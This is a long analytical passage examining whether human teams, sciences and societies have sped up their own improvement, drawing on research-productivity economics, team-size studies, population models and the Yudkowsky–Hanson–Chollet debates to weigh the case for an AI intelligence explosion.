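Volume is an even worse measure of science, where one paper can matter more than thousands of others. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to measure what kind of contribution teams make, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Their disruption index is based on how later work cites a paper. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the original but none of the original's references, because it uses the original as a new starting point. It scores −1 if it cites both the original and some of those references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores.

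Larger teams produced less disruptive work. Wu, Wang and Evans found the same pattern when they compared papers that the same person had written in teams of different sizes, so it does not simply reflect different kinds of people choosing different teams. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, and other scientists noticed their results quickly. Small teams drew on older and less popular ideas, and their influence took longer to appear. The researchers concluded that science needs both small and large teams.

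Critics have questioned whether the index measures disruption. A paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's score regardless of its content. A paper whose references are missing from the database gets a perfect score if anyone cites it. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli analysed the effect of longer reference lists in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* and found that the link between team size and disruption was very small, and that it turned positive for teams of eight or more. The original finding is also only a correlation. The questions that need a large team may be the kind whose answers extend existing ideas, so splitting up a large team would not necessarily make its work more original.

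Recent work on prime numbers fits the original finding well. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. The Polymath Project, an online collaboration open to any mathematician, reduced that figure to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, also working alone, then used a different method to reduce it to 600, and Polymath combined the methods to reach 246. Individuals supplied the breakthroughs, and the group was very good at improving them. (Terence Tao, who led the Polymath effort, found a method like Maynard's independently.)

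Polymath also had fewer contributors than its reputation suggests. The mathematician Timothy Gowers started it in 2009 by inviting blog readers to look for a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics. They had essentially found one after 37 days, but only 27 people had written the project's 800 or so substantive comments.

### Which tasks divide well

Particle physics shows that thousands of people can work together on one problem. Two collaborations of about 3,000 scientists each announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, and their joint 2015 paper on its mass had 5,154 authors. The work divides well because different institutes can build different parts of a detector, provided they agree on how the parts fit together. Each particle collision is also a separate event, so thousands of computers can analyse the data at once. Six theorists had published the prediction that the experiments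 tested in three papers in 1964.

A task divides well when people can work on its parts without constantly consulting each other and can combine the results cheaply. It also helps if checking a result is easier than producing it, as it often is in mathematics. Steps that have to happen in order set a limit that better organisation can't remove. If a share $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence, then $n$ workers can speed it up by a factor of at most

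$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/n}.$$

Engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for computers with many processors. If a tenth of a project is sequential, a thousand people can finish it at most 9.9 times as fast as one person, even if they spend no time on coordination.

### Do teams stop scaling at about five people?

The evidence doesn't support a sharp limit at five people, despite the claim in debates about the intelligence explosion that teams scale well up to about that size and very poorly beyond it. Losses can start earlier, since brainstorming groups of four produce far fewer ideas than four people working alone, or much later, as the crisis-mapping teams of 32 show. In the data of Gote and colleagues, two of the eight measures pointed to a best team size, 7 on one and 19 on the other, but both peaks disappeared once the researchers accounted for how the developers worked together.

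The software data instead show a gradual decline, with output per developer falling by about the same percentage each time the team doubles. Going from 5 developers to 500 would multiply output by roughly 20 to 40, which is well short of a hundredfold but still a large gain. The claim is more plausible for original ideas than for total output. Yudkowsky observes that a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. His tentative explanation, the "hero theory", is that an organisation may have room for only one to five people who feel that their work could be important, and everyone else sees that those positions are taken. He admits that the mechanism isn't especially plausible.

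Yudkowsky also thinks that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. This may be because discoveries depend on earlier ones, so extra people have little to do until someone makes the next discovery. This dependence would also limit a large population of AI researchers, unless they could complete each step faster. Yudkowsky gives more weight to human bureaucracy as an explanation, as in the reply to Chollet.

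## Is research yielding less per researcher, and why?

Yudkowsky has the impression that science gains little from extra scientists, and economists have tried to measure this. They use research productivity, which is progress divided by research effort. If a thousand researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year, and it now takes four thousand to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

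The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* tests the assumption, found in many models of economic growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. It measures research effort by dividing research spending by the typical earnings of college graduates, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. Spending on equipment therefore counts as extra researchers, and a less talented recruit paid half those typical earnings counts as half a person.

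The main example Bloom, Jones and colleagues give is Moore's Law. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. In the 2017 working-paper version, the fall for the industry as a whole ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending is counted. The 347-fold fall for Intel alone is misleading because it mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up that did only 0.4% of the industry's chip research in 1971. Naam's example of a self-improving corporation works better as an example of a self-improving industry.

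The same pattern appears in most of the other areas studied. The ranges in the table come from different ways of counting the relevant research.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years for it to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 |
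| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21 at the faster rate of decline |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | 10 to 19 |
| Sales of individual firms | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

The evidence from medicine is the weakest, because the measure of effort is the number of publications, and scientists can publish more papers without doing more research. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell 4.8-fold between 1975 and 2006 if effort is measured by clinical trials alone, but only 1.2-fold if it is measured by all publications. Productivity also rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so research in a field can get easier for a while.

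For the whole economy, progress means growth in total factor productivity, which is how much the country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of the fall in research productivity comes from the rise in effort, since growth slowed by less than a factor of two.

An OECD essay on the debate found considerable consensus about these facts, provided progress is measured in percentages. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice matters because output per researcher has risen in absolute terms. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistors on a chip by about 3 million, so the number that researchers add each year has also grown about 3 million-fold. With 18 times as many researchers,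 each one adds about 160,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages are still the right measure for an intelligence explosion, because an explosion requires the doubling time to shrink.

### Crowding and exhaustion in one equation

An equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, allows both for crowding among researchers and for the exhaustion of easy discoveries:

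$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises. $L$ is the number of researchers. The constant $\delta$ stands for everything else that affects how efficient research is, including institutions.

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures the stepping-on-toes effect, the loss from duplication and coordination when many people work at once. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the speed by only 41%, and if it is 0, the speed doesn't change.

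The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as people use up the earlier ones (the fishing-out effect), net of the help past discoveries give by providing better tools. When $\beta$ is 0, the two effects cancel, and a fixed number of researchers produces steady percentage growth. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more than a predecessor did in absolute terms but less in percentage terms. Above 1, the absolute additions shrink too. If $\beta$ were negative, percentage growth would speed up with no extra researchers.

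Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $g = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate $n$. Then $g$ stays constant only if the gain from extra researchers exactly cancels the loss from exhaustion, which means

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta}.$$

This is a serious problem for explaining the historical record. When progress is steady and effort is growing, we can infer the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ but not either value separately. In the chip data, effort grew at 6.8% a year and density at 35% (both continuously compounded), so $\beta$ must be about a fifth of $\lambda$. Each row of the next table fits that history equally well. The last two columns show how the predictions differ, starting from a doubling time of two years.

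| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Doubling time just after the number of researchers doubles | Doubling time after 40 years with no growth in researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.0 years | 7.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |

In the top row, there is no crowding, and exhaustion causes the whole decline. In the bottom row, each researcher adds little and progress depends mostly on the passage of time, which is close to Yudkowsky's view of science.

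These two worlds would treat AI researchers very differently. Suppose a laboratory could add ten times as many researchers overnight. With $\lambda$ at 1, progress would at first be ten times as fast, but with $\lambda$ at 0.1 it would be only 26% faster. Now suppose that the number of researchers stays the same but each one thinks and experiments ten times as fast. They would get through the 40 years in the last column in four years, and every doubling time would be a tenth as long. In the bottom row, the doubling time would start at 0.2 years and still be only 0.25 years at the end, so they would keep nearly the whole speedup. In the top row it would lengthen from 0.2 to 0.74 years. Strong crowding is therefore bad news for an AI that can only multiply and good news for one that can think faster. (Experiments may not speed up along with the thinking, in which case both gains shrink.)

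Bloom and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for their main results. They note that weighting researchers by pay already allows for less talented recruits, and that economists have not agreed on another value. With $\lambda$ = 0.75, the yearly decline was 4.1% instead of 5.3% for the whole economy, and 5.1% instead of 6.8% for chips. They also suggest that crowding is worse when research expands suddenly than when it expands over decades. If so, their long-run figures would be a poor guide to a workforce of AI agents, which might grow tenfold in a year.

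*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring these quantities, describes two attempts to combine earlier estimates. One found that returns to a larger stock of ideas diminish only weakly, and the other found that returns to extra research inputs diminish fairly strongly. Taken at face value, these results favour crowding over exhaustion. But the survey also examines data on the US economy, computer chess and other software, and concludes that better statistics cannot make up for poor measures of ideas and uncertainty about the right model.

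### Possible causes of the decline

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky ranks the possible causes by how flattering they are to humanity. The most flattering is that problems are getting harder and fields add scientists at about the pace needed to compensate. Yudkowsky finds this hard to believe, because nobody can match a field's growth to the difficulty of its problems. Intel can plan its hiring around a published roadmap, but scientific fields take as much funding as they can get.

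Jones's equation provides an answer to that objection. If the number of researchers in a field grows faster than before, progress speeds up for a while, but this uses up the accessible discoveries sooner, and the rate of progress settles at $\lambda n/\beta$ without anyone planning it. Steady progress is therefore weak evidence against exhaustion.

The next explanation in Yudkowsky's ranking is that discoveries depend on earlier ones, which would appear in the equation as a low $\lambda$. He accepts that if either of these explanations is right, AIs that merely spread onto more hardware would not scale much better than human scientists do.

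Some of the explanations Yudkowsky ranks are about people. One is Max Planck's observation that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, and hiring more researchers does not speed this up. Next is the "hero theory", that each organisation has a few important positions. Below that is the possibility that society knows how to train people to publish papers but not how to train scientists, a skill that passes from a few experts to their students. Yudkowsky favours the institutional explanations, but he also says that the sociology of science is not really his field. He bases the ranking on his general impression of science and has no measurements to separate one cause from another.

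Bloom and colleagues mention two institutional causes that are easier to check. Established firms may spend more of their research budgets on defending their market position, and governments may have cut back on the basic research that everyone else relies on. Either change would lower $\delta$, and a society could in principle reverse it.

Another explanation is the burden of knowledge, a phrase from a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones. As Bloom and colleagues summarise it, inventors were getting older when they received their first patent and research teams were growing, which Benjamin Jones took as a sign that people have to learn more before they can contribute. Someone who reaches the frontier of their field at 32 instead of 25 and retires at 65 has 33 productive years instead of 40. That 18% loss is far too small to explain an 18-fold decline. Specialisation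 probably has a larger effect. When nobody can learn a whole subject, each problem needs several people, who then have to explain things to one another.

The burden of knowledge and fishing out look the same in the equation, because both get worse as $A$ rises. But the burden of knowledge comes from the time a human brain needs to learn, not from how many discoveries are left. An estimate of $\beta$ from human research therefore reflects both the subject and the people studying it. An AI system trained on the whole literature would face a smaller $\beta$ than human researchers do, though the productivity figures don't show how much smaller.

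### Disruptive papers over time

Researchers outside economics have tried to measure discoveries themselves instead of their results. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the disruption index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. Park and colleagues also found that scientists and inventors were drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, which fits the burden of knowledge. However, the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew quickly, much like the pattern Bloom and colleagues found in chips.

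The index has the same weaknesses for tracking change over time as for comparing teams. Longer reference lists explain some of the decline, and Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that missing references explained much of the rest. Older papers more often have no recorded references, which makes the early averages too high. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains statistically significant after removing those papers. Both claims can be true, since even a small decline is statistically significant in a sample of millions. The original estimate of a decline of more than 90% is probably much too large, and the index is too sensitive to citation habits to measure how hard discoveries have become.

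### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth by assuming that each idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested separately whether research spending still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They matched patents to confidential census records covering every US firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. Earlier researchers had mostly used publicly listed firms, whose share of patents is shrinking.

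Patents per dollar of research fell among listed firms, as others had found, but rose among all firms. Patents that other firms cite, and "breakthrough" patents, increased relative to spending in both groups. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, while firms in information, management and professional services came to produce about two-thirds of them.

Fort and colleagues then measured how a firm's patents change when its own research spending does. Doubling the spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. A firm still gets much less than double the patents for double the money, which resembles the crowding effect inside a single firm, but the shortfall has shrunk. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The growth that patents did not account for declined.

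If this is right, much of the economy-wide fall in research productivity happens after people have had the ideas. The cause might be regulation, weaker competition or some other influence on growth. Fort and colleagues also object that the equation can fit any history if economists choose a new $\beta$ for each industry and period. This is a fair criticism of how Bloom and colleagues use it.

The new findings have limits too. Patents cover only some of the ideas that matter, and firms may have learned to file more of them for the same amount of invention. The steady link with sales growth makes that less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Fort and colleagues also say that growth may have slowed because firms benefit less from each other's ideas, which would still be a problem with ideas. Their objection doesn't apply to the Moore's Law result, because transistors per chip measure the technology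 directly, not through sales or wages. Exhaustion or crowding in chip research is therefore better established than a general shortage of ideas.

Fort and colleagues describe a further explanation from a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu. As more people move into research, the newcomers are on average less suited to it, so measured productivity falls until the influx ends. This effect would be temporary and would not apply to AI researchers of equal ability.

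### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

Thorstad uses the decline in research productivity as one of five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface bite first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. Thorstad's examples include chips, crops and medicines. Approvals of new drugs in the United States fell from more than forty per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s, after allowing for inflation. (Drugs are a doubtful example, since regulators now demand far more evidence than they did in the 1950s.)

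Thorstad anticipates the objection that AI researchers would be different. He grants that they might escape the burden of knowledge, but calls fishing out "a feature of problems, not agents", because the easiest ideas are found first no matter who is looking. He allows that this may not matter much for modest advances beyond current knowledge. But an intelligence explosion requires a long series of improvements, over which even a small decline in yield compounds.

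Suppose the first turn of an improvement loop doubles a system's ability, and each later turn achieves 90% as many doublings as the one before. The total, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, sums to ten doublings, or about a thousandfold, however long the loop runs. If each turn achieves only 70% as many doublings as the one before, the total is just over three doublings, or about tenfold. Diminishing returns limit the total gain in this example, but the limit depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. A thousandfold is at the top of the range that Loosemore and Goertzel, two defenders of the intelligence explosion whom Thorstad cites, take as their minimum target.

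The best reply is that the research effort in the historical figures came mostly from outside the technology. Better chips did help engineers design chips, but most of the 18-fold increase in effort came from firms spending more on people. In recursive self-improvement, progress itself would supply the effort. What happens then depends on whether each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires. The historical figures can't settle this, because they show only that progress stayed constant as effort grew.

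Yudkowsky made a version of this point in 2013, more than a decade before Thorstad's paper. He argued that Moore's Law depends on the engineers, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's Law. If engineers at constant speed double computing speed in 18 months, engineers running on the resulting computers should need nine months for the next doubling, and each later doubling should take half as long as the one before, which is hyperbolic growth. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers, and no longer expects chips to play much of a part, since new factories take too long to build. His argument is that progress should speed up by some amount. For it not to speed up at all, chips would have to become much harder to improve just when AIs started designing them.

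The measurements Thorstad cites give this reply some support. Chip research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, which means it doubled about every ten years, while transistor density doubled five times per decade. A twofold increase in effort was therefore enough to keep density growing at a steady rate of 32-fold per decade. If effort had also risen 32-fold per decade, in proportion to density, progress would have accelerated sharply. Bloom and colleagues point out that diminishing returns are mildest in chips, with a $\beta$ of only 0.2. Productivity there fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly.

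For the economy as a whole, the same arithmetic supports Thorstad's view. Bloom and colleagues estimate its $\beta$ at 3.4, so each doubling of total factor productivity requires roughly eleven times the research effort. A loop in which doubling productivity only doubled research effort would therefore slow down. The estimate may be too high if Fort and colleagues are right that something other than a lack of ideas is holding growth back, but such a loop could speed up only if $\beta$ were below 1.

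Thorstad also draws on a review which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence behaves the same way, doubling computing power would make each AI researcher only slightly better. But the added computing power could instead be used to run twice as many researchers of the old quality, and how much the extra researchers would add depends on $\lambda$.

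## Have human societies and organisations raised their own intelligence?

One turn of the improvement loop can take a human society centuries, so anyone looking for a human takeoff has to look at thousands of years. It also matters what improved. In an office where clerks keep accounts by hand, a course in arithmetic makes each clerk more able. A filing system lets the office handle accounts that no single clerk could keep track of, even if the clerks are no cleverer. Neither change makes the next improvement arrive sooner unless the clerks use their extra capacity to invent better courses and filing systems. An intelligence explosion also requires the rate of improvement to rise repeatedly.

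### From language to the scientific method

Language clearly raised the rate. In a 2020 study of the long-run record for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman suggests that before language, a new technique such as the handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventors' descendants did. Speech let an idea spread to people who had never met the inventor. It also produced what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, in which each generation starts from what the last one knew.

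Evans and colleagues credit leaps in intelligence to social organisation rather than better brains. Their earliest example is that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. This example fits their claim poorly, because the research behind it links larger groups to larger brains. Human brains also roughly tripled in size over the two or three million years before recorded history, so better brains may have made language possible. Their claim fits the last ten thousand years better, because societies changed enormously in that time with hardly any change in the brain.

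Writing mainly increased what people could do together. It let institutions make plans that outlasted any of their members, and it let a scholar correct the work of someone who had died centuries earlier. It also sped up later improvement, but this effect built up very slowly. The first scientific journals appeared more than four thousand years after the first Sumerian tablets.

The notation for numbers shows the feedback more directly. With Roman numerals, people did most of their multiplication on counting boards, which left no record to check. The ten digits, which spread through Europe after about 1200, let anyone multiply on paper. In 1614 John Napier published logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and astronomers used them to calculate planetary tables. Errors in printed tables led Charles Babbage to design a calculating engine in the 1820s, and electronic computers followed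 in the 1940s. Each tool for calculating helped people make the next one, and the gaps between them shrank from about 400 years to 200 and then 120. (That pattern is weak evidence, since anyone who chooses the milestones can make the gaps shrink.)

The scientific method is the best candidate for a self-reinforcing improvement, because people can use controlled experiments to test methods of teaching, managing and doing research. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, notes that growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. Science was only one of the causes, and the growth rate did not rise comparably in the twentieth century.

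### Schooling and IQ scores

Schooling raises the ability of individuals. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by about one to five points. Average scores also rose by roughly three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Psychologists disagree about how much of the rise is a real gain in ability and how much is familiarity with the abstract puzzles in the tests. In some countries, including Norway and Denmark, scores later stopped rising or fell.

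These gains don't seem to have sped up improvement. Research productivity in the United States fell by about 5% a year over much the same period, according to Bloom and colleagues, though it might have fallen faster without the extra schooling. Education also has a long generation time, because a child takes about twenty years to become a teacher or researcher and has to learn from the beginning what the previous generation already knew.

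### Do larger populations have better technology?

A society can also become more capable by growing. More people have more ideas, and a larger population is less likely to lose an idea. If only five people know how to build a canoe, they can all die in one bad winter, and the skill dies with them.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this into a model in 2004 to explain the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones had argued that its few thousand inhabitants then gradually lost skills, including fishing and making bone tools. In Henrich's model, each generation copies its most skilled member, and most learners end up worse than the person they copied. If one learner in a hundred does at least as well, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of including such a person, while a group of 500 has a 99% chance.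 Over many generations, skill rises in the large group and decays in the small one.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the result depends on everybody copying the best person. If children learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, population size no longer has this effect. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents.

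The same team also disputes that Tasmanian technology declined. Henrich had contrasted a Tasmanian toolkit of about 24 items with mainland toolkits containing hundreds more. In *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) traced those figures to Jones, who had guessed the mainland number and not compared like with like. The Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making stone tools, clothes and canoes.

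Evidence from other islands is more favourable to Henrich. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing technology of ten Oceanian societies around the time of early European contact. Islands with smaller populations had simpler equipment. The societies ranged from Malekula, with about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, to Hawaii, with about 275,000 people and 71. The sample is small, and Dwight Read argued in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that these data do not support Henrich's model.

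*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found the same pattern in 40 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. Collard and colleagues found no such link among hunter-gatherers, for whom the environment seems to matter most. Even where the link exists, larger populations may be a result of better tools, which helped feed more people, rather than their cause.

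Experiments can separate cause from effect, but their findings conflict. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students draw arrowheads or fishing nets in a computer game, working in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Over 15 rounds, they could see their teammates' designs and scores and revise their own. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, the groups of 8 and 16 did best and about equally well, which suggests the benefit of group size levels off. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

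A later experiment with paper planes, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, also went against the theory. Designs improved over successive "generations" when each participant could learn from one predecessor, but not when each could learn from two or four. The extra examples included better planes but may have overloaded participants' working memory.

*Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) still describes the effect of population size as highly debated. A large population probably helps a society keep complex technology, at least once the society produces its own food. However, this concerns the level of technology a population can support. For progress to speed up, better technology must also increase the population.

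### Kremer's feedback between people and ideas

Michael Kremer's model contains exactly this loop. It treats everybody as a potential inventor, and in its simplest version neither crowding nor exhaustion slows anyone down. In terms of Jones's equation for research, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. If $N$ is the population and $A$ the level of technology, then technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people:

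$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta N.$$

The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology improves, people have more surviving children, until there are so many people on the same land that income per person falls back to its old level. Kremer takes the share of land in production to be at most about a third. In that case, doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people. Each person then has an eighth of the land they had before, which halves what they can produce, and the better technology makes up the difference. The percentage growth of population is therefore three times that of technology, so

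$$\frac{dN}{dt} = 3\delta N^2.$$

This is the hyperbolic curve of the runaway case, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to size. Kremer's population estimates broadly fit it.

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
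| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |

Kremer also uses a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 the Old World, which was the largest region and started with the most people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out long before. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120. That calculation ignores other differences between the regions, such as climate and which plants and animals people could domesticate.

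The loop broke when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. In Kremer's fuller model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, and above a certain income families shrink. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extended the earlier curve and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population that day was a little over 8 billion. People still had new ideas, but more technology no longer produced more people. AI agents may not share this limit, since their numbers depend on hardware rather than births.

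### How good are the early figures?

Most of Kremer's numbers come from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they had "not often" pulled figures out of the sky. Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traced the estimates for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, so it might have been a single jump.

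A small error in a population estimate can hide or create a trend. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures growth accelerates, with the doubling time falling from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,130 years after it. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, or 1.5 times as many, growth slows instead, and the doubling time rises from about 1,670 years to about 2,040.

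Garfinkel also warns that the model may not predict runaway growth if economists estimate a key parameter from more recent data. Kremer's fullest estimate puts $\beta$ at 0.6 and $\lambda$ at 1.2, so research gets only slightly harder as technology advances, and extra people help more than proportionally. Bloom and colleagues put $\beta$ at 3.1 for the American economy, with $\lambda$ at 1. At those values, each doubling of technology would require about 8.6 times as many researchers to keep growth at the same pace. Malthus's mechanism supplies only eight times as many people, so growth would slow slightly instead of exploding. The estimates differ largely because Kremer assumed that research effort grows as fast as the population, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured it directly and found that it had grown much faster.

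Roodman ran a more careful statistical test, using the value of world output instead of population. His model includes random shocks such as plagues, and he fitted it to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. The fitted growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about 3.5 times as large, which would send output to infinity around 2047. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the futures the model generated from earlier history, so the Industrial Revolution looks like more than an ordinary fluctuation around a smooth curve. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

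In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, but objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested Kremer's claim that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to size. A growth rate that rises less steeply with size still speeds up without limit. Another commenter agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but said that growth clearly accelerated over the centuries with good data.

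The doubling time of the human population fell from many thousands of years to a few decades. Whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in two or three jumps matters little for the argument from human groups, because either way a collective has taken off on a scale of millennia. The premise that no collective has taken off holds only for particular firms and institutions, or over shorter periods.

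### Attempts to do it on purpose

Douglas Engelbart, an American computer engineer, tried to make humanity better at improving itself, which nobody had been trying to do for most of this history. In 1962 he proposed using computers to increase people's ability to solve problems. His own laboratory would be the first user, and his team would use its tools to build better ones. Engelbart distinguished an organisation's ordinary work from the work of improving it, and wanted to invest in getting better at making improvements. In 1968 his team showed the public the computer mouse, videoconferencing and linked documents.

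In *Friendly Teams*, part of a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson treats Engelbart's team as a test of fast self-improvement. Hanson had imagined a firm called UberTool, whose tools improve one another so quickly that the firm more or less takes over the world. Engelbart's team seemed an ideal real candidate because it understood the most powerful technology of the century years before anyone else. Yet its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubts that the team would have done much better even if it had seen a demonstration of today's software.

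Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive", because it improved the engineers' tools but not their brains. By Amdahl's law, if typing, filing and finding documents take up a fifth of an engineer's time, even perfect tools for those jobs would make the engineer only 1.25 times as productive.

Both explanations could be true. The software industry later became the large community that Hanson describes, and its tools are far better than Engelbart's. But for decades people still did most of the thinking, and no software firm improved itself at an ever faster rate. Engelbart's programme is a weak test because it lasted only about a decade.

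Randomised trials give cleaner evidence on whether organisations can improve themselves, though on a smaller scale. Nicholas Bloom, who later led the study of research productivity, and his colleagues ran a trial at large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants gave some plants several months of free help with basic practices such as recording machine breakdowns and tracking stock, while other plants received only a short assessment. The results, published in 2013, showed that the months of help raised productivity by 17% in the first year.

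Since the people and machines were mostly the same, this was a gain in what the people in each firm could do together. But it did not lead to a series of further gains. When the researchers returned about eight years after the trial, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, partly because managers had left. This shows that an organisation can lose an improvement when the people who understand it leave. The plants were still better run than the comparison group, and some of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firms. Because the help had come from outside, the trial doesn't show how much a firm could achieve if it kept working on its own methods.

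### Linear progress or exponential growth?

Chollet claims that civilisation's improvement loop has produced only linear progress. He argues that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics is advancing no faster than it did in 1920, and that medicine has improved at a steady pace for decades. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky finds this an odd description of the last 10,000 years and says a graph of world output refutes it on almost any timescale. Chollet expects bottlenecks to stop any self-improving system from growing exponentially. Yudkowsky answers that people work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200.

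Chollet and Yudkowsky could both be right, because Chollet's claim is about discoveries and Yudkowsky's is about output. If scientists make ten useful discoveries every year and each one raises output by 0.2%, the total number of discoveries grows linearly while output grows exponentially, at about 2% a year. Physics also has no agreed unit of progress, so Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries is a judgement, and recent proofs by AI systems have made his claim about mathematics out of date.

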